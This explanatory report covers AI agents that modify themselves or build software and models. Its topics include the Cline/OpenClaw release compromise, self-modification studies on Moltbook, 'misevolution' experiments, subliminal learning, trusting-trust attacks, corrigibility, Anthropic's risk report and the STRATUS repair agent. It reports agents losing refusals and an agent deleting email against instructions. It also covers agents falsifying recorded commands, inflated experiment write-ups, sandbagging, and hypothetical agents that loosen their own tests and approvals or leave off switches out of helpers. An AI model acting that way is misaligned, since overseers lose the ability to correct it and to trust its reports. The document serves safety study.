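According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in a public database of software flaws, the unauthorised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and the maintainers released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. They withdrew the unauthorised version seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared. StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of affected computers may be lower, since one computer can download a package more than once.

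The Cline program itself was identical to the previous version. The outsider had only added an instruction to install OpenClaw, so a developer who tried the update would have found that Cline worked normally.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes thousands of systems that had a rogue copy of OpenClaw with full access to each machine. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the update did not start its background service. Plate's account is more precise, since an agent that isn't running can't use its access, but the low impact depended on what the outsider chose to install.

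The maintainers revoked the stolen credential and now publish each release through an automated GitHub process that proves its identity. They found no evidence that users' data had leaked, according to AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI*. Withdrawing the update did not remove OpenClaw from computers that already had it, and the advisory told users to look for it and uninstall it themselves.

The assistant's job was to answer messages, which is first-order work. No one could have told from a list of its duties that it could affect thousands of computers. The damage it could do depended on what its permissions connected to, and access to a release process is in effect access to every machine that accepts the releases. The connection was more dangerous because Cline's credentials for nightly test versions gave the same access as those for official releases. The update was downloaded about 500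 times an hour, so withdrawing it after one hour would have prevented about 3,500 downloads.

The security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, compares the incident to a "confused deputy", a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for someone who has none. Developers had authorised Cline to act on their computers, and Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated.

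### The files that make up an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that appeared in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer and can manage email, run programs and browse the web without waiting for a request. A language model from a company such as Anthropic or Google does the reasoning. The model remembers nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw keeps whatever should carry over in ordinary text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists them:

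| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities and notes on local tools |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions |
| memory/ | A log for each day |
| skills/ | Skills for particular kinds of task |

OpenClaw puts the main files into the model's input on every turn, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), so an edit takes effect almost immediately. Both the owner and the agent can edit the files, and OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to keep SOUL.md current. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes this continual adaptation as central to OpenClaw's design.

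Write access has practical benefits. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents whose web browser stopped working after a restart. The agents found the missing components, installed them and wrote a script to prevent the problem from recurring.

When an agent edits SOUL.md, it changes how it will behave in later sessions. These edits skip the usual review, tests and staged rollout unless the owner adds them.

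### Two days on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. According to Krebs on Security, it had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. An agent that reads the forum and then edits its own files could pick up instructions from strangers' agents.

For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for 48 hours. They used four models and three starting versions of SOUL.md. The most trusting version told the agent to trust others unconditionally, the middle version asked for cooperation with limited checking, and the strictest put security first and required verification.

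The agents stored what they had learned in six forms: the current conversation, new text files, logs, Python code, skill files and SOUL.md. How much they rewrote SOUL.md depended on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active, while less capable models read the posts without changing their own configuration. Agents that started with the strictest version of SOUL.md mostly kept it. Liu and colleagues measured how many lines of the file changed, not how often agents edited it.

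Liu and colleagues also did not trace particular edits to particular posts. They had an agent sort the forum's posts by topic. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks. They give the combined share as 38%, presumably because some posts counted as both. In random samples, each topic made up only about 12% of posts. They suspect that people had interfered with the forum and that the emphasis on security made the agents warier. That is plausible, but they report no comparison with agents that spent the two days elsewhere.

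They then showed the models 30 web pages designed to trick an agent into harmful acts, such as giving away its credentials. Each model faced the pages with its initial SOUL.md and again with a rewritten one:

| Model | Successful attacks, initial file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
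| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Attacks succeeded less often with every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that self-modification on Moltbook preserved safety, but the evidence is thin. All four models used the same rewritten file, which came from a MiniMax agent that had started with the middle version. For the other three models, the test measured the effect of adopting another agent's instructions, not of rewriting their own. For two of the models, the improvement amounted to a single page. The team tested only changes to SOUL.md because the other forms of storage were hard to reproduce, and it used no leading closed models. A forum whose popular posts recommended trusting everyone might have had the opposite effect.

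### Drift through model, memory, tools and workflow

Some of the same researchers had earlier found much worse results in experiments without a forum. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for changes an agent makes to itself that have unintended harmful effects. They tested changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer).

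On the model route, an agent that trained itself on tasks it had failed began carrying out harmful requests it had previously refused.

A coding agent kept a memory of lessons summarised from its past work and read them before each new task. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes and 54.4% after three rounds of note-taking, though its model did not change.

Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, when its performance collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate the two. The agent behaved as if someone had edited a refund rule, though nobody had. The first fifty rounds gave no warning of the collapse, just as the five uneventful phases at Rogers gave no warning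 of the failure there.

Shao and colleagues had agents write small software tools for one task, then gave them a similar task in which security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was flawed from the start, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

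Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular projects and offered the copies to agents as possible tools. Of six models, the one that refused most often refused only 7.3% of the copies.

A program searched for the agent workflow, or sequence of steps, that scored best on ordinary coding problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code with its original workflow and 5.6% with the highest-scoring one.

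Shao and colleagues then added short reminders to the agents' instructions. For memory, the reminder told the agent to treat its notes as references and make an independent decision. Each row below uses a different model, so the rows are not comparable with one another:

| Route | What the agent should refuse | Refused before the change | Refused after it | Refused with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
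| Memory | Requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Outside projects with hidden malicious code | Does not apply | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training, tried instead of a reminder, raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

Liu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers to customer-service questions without memories of shortcuts that had earned good ratings. With those memories, all its answers were unsafe, and a reminder made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested, with or without such memories. On sales questions, the reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe answers from 90% to none but raised those of two other models from 80% to 100%.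 Each field had only about ten questions, so a difference of ten percentage points is one answer.

Reminders worked best against malicious outside code, at least for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 86% of the malicious projects without a reminder and 3% with one, but it reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases with or without a reminder. This is likely because a model can find malicious code if it looks for it, while a tool the agent made itself may be harmless until the agent uses it for the wrong job.

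The experiments establish that an agent can become less safe without an attacker or any change to its model, but these percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. In the main memory tests, the researchers wrote the remembered experiences themselves and chose ones that rewarded a bad shortcut. An AI model did much of the judging, and the newest models tested are now about a year old.

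### Why reading an instruction file is not enough

The winning workflow would probably have passed a review. It produced three answers independently and then selected one, which is a common way to improve accuracy, and none of its steps concerned safety. But the selection step tended to favor more detailed answers, and when the request was for harmful code, those were often more harmful. A reviewer could have understood every step without foreseeing this.

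Instruction files are harder to judge than most program code, because the same words have different effects on different models. In the Moltbook study, the attack pages never succeeded against MiniMax-M2.1 but succeeded ten times against Qwen3-32B, even though the text in SOUL.md was identical. An owner who switches to a cheaper model may therefore change how the agent behaves without editing its instructions.

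A clear instruction may also fail. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security, the agent began deleting her email anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. A reviewer would have approved the instruction, but nothing in the software enforced it.

The files also don't contain everything that affects the agent. Notes about tools in AGENTS.md offer guidance but don't control which tools the agent can use. OpenClaw stores settings, credentials and session records outside the workspace. It also shortens long files when it loads them, by default to 20,000 characters each, so the model may not receive all of a file that a reviewer has read in full.

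Restoring an old version of an agent's instructions may not restore its old behaviour either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which an agent's self-description first asked for cautious answers. The experimenters replaced it with one that asked for quick, decisive answers, and simulated users rewarded speed and confidence while the agent built up memories. When the experimenters restored the original text, the agent kept much of its decisive manner because the memories remained. Restoring the old code at Knight Capital failed for a similar reason.

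Withholding write access can avoid much of the problem. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, none of which could write to its own SOUL.md, a restriction meant to keep its personality from drifting. This protects the file, but an agent that can write to its memory can still drift through what it stores there. Blocking writes to both would remove much of what people use OpenClaw for.

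### Comparing the record with the actual state

A reviewer who approves edits one at a time may also miss their combined effect. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe a hypothetical agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval that governed the tool. Each edit might seem tolerable, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker checks, which Gertler and colleagues call "progressive envelope degradation". The agent in this example extends its own authority in small steps, whereas Barnes and colleagues worried about companies doing so.

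Their remedy concerns the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools, instructions and permissions. The operator declares in advance which parts may change and records the configuration at the start of a run. During the run, a log stores every important change with its old and new values, who requested it and who authorised it. A separate observer then inspects the real configuration. If the log is complete, then:

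**starting configuration + recorded changes = actual configuration**

If an OpenClaw agent's log contains only one edit to AGENTS.md but the observer also finds a new skill, something changed without a record, and the owner can investigate before the agent uses the skill again. The comparison can also reveal a change to a part that was supposed to stay fixed, or total change above a set limit. Like Terraform's drift check, the comparison misses anything it does not cover, so an observer of OpenClaw would have to watch the settings outside the workspace and all six forms of storage in the Moltbook study.

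The log must be stored where the agent cannot alter it. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in Git, but the local copy is in a folder the agent can write to. A copy on a server where the agent can't rewrite the history would be better evidence.

Even a protected log can contain false entries. An independent investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined were false in places, though Gertler and colleagues note that all the falsification was small in scale. They therefore want each change recorded at the point where it takes effect, and the record checked against an independent observer's findings. They found no sign in Claude Code's documentation that the tool produces a dedicated record of this kind, although its session logs and permission records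 would allow a partial reconstruction.

A record that matches the actual state is accurate, but the changes it lists may still be unsafe. The harmful workflow in the misevolution experiments could have been recorded perfectly. To find out whether a change is safe, the owner has to test the changed agent, for example by running it against a fixed set of attack pages after every edit to SOUL.md. Testing takes time and money, and it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

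A software publisher can attach a signed statement to a package saying where and how it was built. Plate advises users to watch for a package that normally has one but suddenly lacks it. Cline began publishing with these statements after the February incident. A missing statement can expose a release that someone published with a stolen credential, but if an outsider steers the official release process, the release will still carry a genuine statement.

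## AI agents that help build AI models

AI companies already use agents to help build AI models. The agents write training code, produce training data, run experiments and build the software that monitors other models. An agent doing this work can change a product that millions of people use and that other agents may run on, whereas an OpenClaw agent that edits its own instruction files changes how one agent will behave.

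### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

Some of this work has clear benefits. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent of that name had improved Google's data centres, its chips and the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

1. Engineers supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it.
2. Two Gemini models propose changes. The faster model explores many ideas, and the more capable one makes fewer, better suggestions.
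3. The test runs each new version and scores it.
4. A database stores the versions and selects some of them as starting points for the next round.

One of the programs it improved belongs to Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while most of its processors are idle, or the reverse, and no new job can then use what is left. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for choosing a machine that avoids this waste. Google DeepMind's white paper on the agent prints the rule:

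**score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)**

Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 |
| B | 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

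The rule selects machine A, which has the higher score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal fractions of both resources, and it grows quickly as the fractions diverge. The job would leave machine B with 2 processors and 72 gigabytes of memory, and much of that memory might go unused.

By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It was a second-order change, since Borg applies the rule whenever it places a job. Google DeepMind says that because the rule is readable code, engineers can interpret it, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. A reviewer can work through the table above by hand, which would be impossible if a neural network chose the machine. However, a reviewer cannot tell from reading the rule whether it suits Google's mix of jobs,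 so it also needed testing on realistic workloads.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training repeats constantly. This made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up roughly 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve reduced this kind of work from weeks of experts' time to days of automated experiments. The agent also proposed removing unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, and the proposal had to pass checks that the new circuit still calculated correctly.

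AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it cut the training time of its own successors by 1%. That is far from a runaway process. Even if ten generations of models each cut training time by another 1%, the total reduction would be 9.6%.

These tasks suit an agent because a program can check the answer. For example, it can check whether a matrix multiplication is correct and time how long it takes. It is much harder to write a test for whether a model is honest or will behave well in situations its developers did not foresee.

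### An agent that improves a safety monitor

Researchers working on Gemini have also used AlphaEvolve for safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is about probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag signs of trouble, such as a user seeking help with an attack. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a script for a simple probe and had it search for designs that made fewer errors. They selected two, one from early in the search and one from the end. Both resembled MultiMax, another design in the study, which AlphaEvolve had not been given.

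The researchers recommend such agents for safety problems that can be reduced to one number or a few. They also describe how much work people still had to do. They typically began a project with a small run, then compared the measurements AlphaEvolve had optimised with others it had not. The second set lagged behind, so they had to find out why before starting a larger run. An agent that optimises a score may find designs that score well but do less well at the job the score represents. The researchers could see this gap only because they had kept some measurements out of the search.

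This precaution is especially important for a monitor. If a faster calculation gives wrong answers, training fails or the model gets visibly worse. But a probe that misses an attack raises no alarm, so an engineer sees the same output as if there had been no attack. The loosened fraud rule in the earlier example had the same problem.

### How much of the work people still steer

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025, and has since reached 75%. Human developers review this code. The figures count code that AI wrote, regardless of who decided what it should do, so they do not measure revision authority.

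Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stated that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, a figure that comes closer than the first to measuring who is in control. The report found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but it found no significant acceleration of the process from end to end. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong results to increases in computing power and in the organisation's investment.

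The remaining 12% may still be many changes. In a hypothetical laboratory that makes 10,000 changes a week, agents would complete 1,200 without a person's help. Whether that is dangerous depends on what those changes affect, which the percentage does not show. If they are mostly routine corrections, they matter less than a single unsupervised edit to a new model's training data.

A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, described agents with more authority. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the laboratory control part of its computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, and carry them out. People can see the agents' reasoning. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they choose. An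 agent that chooses experiments influences which changes its developers will consider, even if a person approves every change to the final model.

In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here refers to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. According to Faisal, he also insisted that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. His remarks are hard to reconcile with October's finding of no significant acceleration. Both could be true if agents help with many parts of the work while another part, such as waiting for large training runs, sets the overall pace. But the October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, while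 the later remarks came from interviews.

Anthropic's public statements are less precise. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. He was describing a few people and did not say how much of the company's code AI wrote. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has since examined non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the material could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

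Tests of independent research give a lower estimate of what agents can do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether an agent could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that it had never seen. The human method trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

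The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. This is a problem for any laboratory where people supervise agents by reading summaries of experiments, because a supervisor can follow the usual review standard and still be misled by an inflated summary into approving a change to a model.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about what the growing use of AI in research means. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, which could speed up progress and make AI harder for people to understand and control. Others saw it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use. There is reason to check agents' work on models in either case, because ordinary software can also cause costly failures, as Knight Capital's update did.

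### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Companies often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has produced. The text can be inspected first, and someone might reasonably assume that a student cannot learn what the text does not contain. Cloud and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2025 with an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment:

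1. The researchers tell the teacher to display a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They train the student on the teacher's numbers, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student a question about the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes names the cat, and it may do so with the teacher's enthusiasm. One answer began "Purrfect!"

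A fondness for cats is harmless, but the experiment shows a weakness in a common safeguard, filtering the training data. A filter removes examples that contain something its designers can recognise. A filter for the word "cat" would remove nothing from this dataset, and neither would a stricter one that rejected anything other than numbers. Since the student sees only numbers, the trait must be carried by which numbers the teacher tends to choose. No single sequence needs to look odd, so a person could read every line and approve the data in good faith.

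This makes training data different from other material that reviewers examine. At Rogers, reviewers could at least have seen the deletion in the procedure, whereas the reviewer in the number experiment does not know which lines to ask about.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 family through OpenAI's training service, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in another small model, Gemma 3 4B. But OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains a customer's model, so outsiders cannot examine the conditions that produced the most reliable results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* therefore focuses on open models, whose training researchers can control.

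As its title states, that paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap method of adjusting a finished model. Ordinary training may change every number in a model. LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the adjusted table is

**W′ = W + B × A**

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

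If the effect does come from LoRA, a company could reduce the risk by choosing another training method, and there would be less reason to worry about large models trained from scratch on mixed data. The finding would still matter, because many organisations adjust models with LoRA because it is cheap. These organisations can record which model produced each dataset and what instructions that model had at the time. In the number experiment, the instruction to be obsessed with cats would have revealed far more than the data. They can also test the student afterwards.

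### A clean text and a compromised program

Programmers have known since the 1980s that inspecting the input to an automated process may not be enough. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. The lecture concerns compilers, the programs that turn human-written source text into the binary code that a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, and an older version usually produces the new one.

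Thompson imagined a compiler that somebody had altered in two ways. When it processed the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it processed the source text of a compiler, it added both alterations to the result. The person responsible could then delete every trace from the source text, because the binary would pass the alterations on:

| Compiler in use | Source text of the new compiler | New compiler |
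|---|---|---|
| Honest | Clean | Honest |
| Honest | Altered | Altered |
| Altered | Clean | Altered |

Only the second row describes a fault that a reviewer could find by reading the source. In the third row, the reviewer would approve clean source text, and the problem would continue through every later version. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source text protects people from using untrusted code.

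David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, published a practical answer in 2005 and developed it in a doctoral dissertation in 2009. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source text with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source text says, although its binary will look different because another compiler produced it.
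2. Use that result to compile the same source text again.
3. Have the suspect compiler compile its own source text, and compare the two binaries bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is honest, the programs used in steps 2 and 3 follow the same source code, so they should produce identical output. A hidden alteration would make the outputs differ. Wheeler used the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and showed that it detected a deliberately corrupted compiler.

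The second compiler can be a poor one, as long as it does not contain the same hidden alteration. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source text, so people must still read the text to learn whether it is safe.

As with Thompson's binary, people cannot learn what a trained AI model will do by reading it. Wheeler's answer is harder to apply to models because it relies on an exact match. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training code and data, but two training runs seldom produce identical weights, and runs that begin with different teacher models certainly would not. Developers can therefore only compare how two models behave on a set of tests, which may miss a hidden trait.

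The idea of an independent second tool is still useful for checking agents' work. Suppose an agent writes training code, and one AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults in it. The chance that a second reviewer misses a fault as well is

**chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed**

If one reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding a second that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes reduces the share missed to 1%. A second reviewer that is a copy of the first and always makes the same mistakes catches nothing more, so the share stays at 10%. Models from different developers fall between these cases, because they learn from much of the same public text and sometimes from each other's output. A company that uses one model to write, review and test its code has the least independent checks.

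### Keeping an agent's creations open to correction

Thompson's compiler passed on a hidden fault. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked in 2015 how an agent could be made to pass on a safety property. Their paper *Corrigibility* uses that word for an agent that cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. They required such an agent to do four things:

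- tolerate or assist its developers' attempts to change it or switch it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the developers
- preserve the developers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems

The fourth requirement is the one that applies to agents that build models. Without it, an agent could obey its developers perfectly and still build models that do not follow their instructions.

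The paper shows why this is difficult to guarantee for an agent that maximizes its expected score. Such an agent earns points by working, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing its off switch. Armstrong had suggested removing that reason by crediting the agent, whenever somebody presses the switch, with the points it would otherwise have expected to earn. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

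But the credit also makes the agent indifferent to whether the switch works. Suppose the agent is about to build a helper and can choose whether to give it an off switch. In this invented example, the switch takes some effort to build and costs one point:

| Helper | Points if nobody presses the switch | Points credited if somebody does | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an off switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
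| With an off switch | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The agent leaves out the switch because doing so saves a point, and it loses nothing if people later need to stop the helper. It places no value on control when control would lower its score, though it has no wish to escape control. Soares and his co-authors did not find a formula that met all their requirements and presented the question as open.

Today's language models do not calculate points explicitly like this, so the proof does not transfer directly to them. The choice in the table is still realistic, because an agent that optimises a system for speed might remove a check that slows it down if the measurements it works with do not count the check's benefits.

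### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic instead describes the behaviour it wants and trains the model towards it. The company published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* lists being "broadly safe" first in its summary, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of its development.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Claude should work on other models. Claude should shape a model only in directions that fit its instructions and the intentions behind them. It should not steer training towards its own views on what the model should learn, or try to preserve its own traits in the model. If Anthropic asks it to evaluate or monitor other models, including its copies and successors, it should do so without special leniency. It should also give heavy weight to keeping its work, and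 the models it helps build, understandable to people.

If somebody asks Claude for training data that might produce a harmful model, the constitution allows it to help, refuse or ask what the data is for. Claude may not pretend to help while corrupting the data. Developers would want this rule because, as the number experiment shows, they may be unable to find corrupted data by looking at it. An open refusal delays them a little, but they know about it.

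These rules cover much of the same ground as the fourth requirement in *Corrigibility*, and the request for understandable work matches what Google's engineers valued in AlphaEvolve's scheduling code. But Soares and his co-authors wanted a design that would give an agent no reason to leave the off switch out of the systems it builds, whereas Anthropic's constitution states intentions that training may instil imperfectly. Anthropic accepts this, and gives safety its high priority partly because a model might have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Training that produced those flaws could also weaken the model's commitment to safety, so other evidence is needed about how models behave.

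### METR's judgement of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic presented its own evidence in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without anyone noticing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report treats the risks of automated AI research separately, as a second route to catastrophe.

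Anthropic considered its models more likely to cause catastrophic harm when used inside the company, where they work on Anthropic's own systems, than when used by customers. One danger it assessed was "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. In safety research, that could leave a company with weaker tools and no single failure to investigate. Anthropic judged that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of this kind. The safeguards listed in the report include monitoring of internal use, isolated environments for training and testing, and reviews of proposed code changes.

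METR's evaluators gave the argument qualified support in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

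The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A judgement that rests on models' limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. METR published a second review in November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning for automated AI research.

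## STRATUS: a repair agent that must be able to undo its changes

When a computer system fails at night, an alert usually wakes an engineer. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that AI agents should respond first, fix what they can, and call a person only for a novel problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but worries about outages too complex for the agents. The agents will have permission to make changes, so they may attempt a repair, make the outage worse and try again. The people who step in would then have to understand the original fault, the effects of every failed repair, and agents that may still be making changes.

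The incident Hochstein described was a prediction. STRATUS, a research system for repairing cloud services, addresses part of the problem by undoing a failed repair before trying another.

### Four agents and one rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A detection agent watches for failures, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Only the mitigation and undo agents can change the service. A conventional program decides which agent runs next.

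STRATUS scores how badly the service is doing:

**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Each repair attempt follows a rule that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. In words, the service must be no worse after an attempt than before it, or STRATUS undoes the whole attempt. If μ stands for severity, the rule is:

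**keep the changes if μ(after) ≤ μ(before); otherwise restore the state before the attempt**

An attempt that ends in a crash always fails this test. The rule rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the service at a time, which STRATUS enforces with a lock.
- Undo is faithful, meaning that it restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each attempt is bounded. STRATUS allows at most 20 commands.

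Each repair attempt that STRATUS keeps leaves the failure no more severe than before, and undoing an attempt returns the severity to its previous level. Between attempts, severity therefore never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the failure, however many attempts there are. STRATUS stops after nine retries, and engineers who take over then should find the service no worse than it was at the start.

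Suppose an online shop has four alerts, each worth one point, and no other trouble:

| Moment | Severity | What STRATUS does |
|---|---|---|
| Failure detected | 4 | Starts the first repair |
| First repair ends, with two new alerts | 6 | Undoes it, because 6 is more than 4 |
| Undo ends | 4 | Starts a different repair |
| Second repair ends, with three alerts cleared | 1 | Keeps it, because 1 is less than 4 |

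Without the undo, the same second repair would have left the severity at 3, because the two alerts from the first repair would have remained.

The guarantee covers only the states between repair attempts, so customers can still experience a worse problem during an attempt. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before STRATUS undoes the repair. The limit of 20 commands shortens such periods but does not limit the harm done during them.

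The proof also assumes that the service stays the same unless one of the agents changes it, but real outages can spread or ease on their own. The rule may therefore undo a good repair if an unrelated fault adds three alerts during it, or keep a harmful repair if an unrelated fault clears up. The lock does not prevent this because it controls only STRATUS's own agents, not engineers or other software.

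### How STRATUS undoes a repair

STRATUS works on services that run on Kubernetes. Each time it changes part of a service, it saves the earlier version on a stack. To undo its changes, it restores the saved versions, starting with the most recent, and Kubernetes adjusts the programs to match.

STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that wait for a person to type something. Without these restrictions, about one command in ten would have left the agent hanging when it used GPT-4o.

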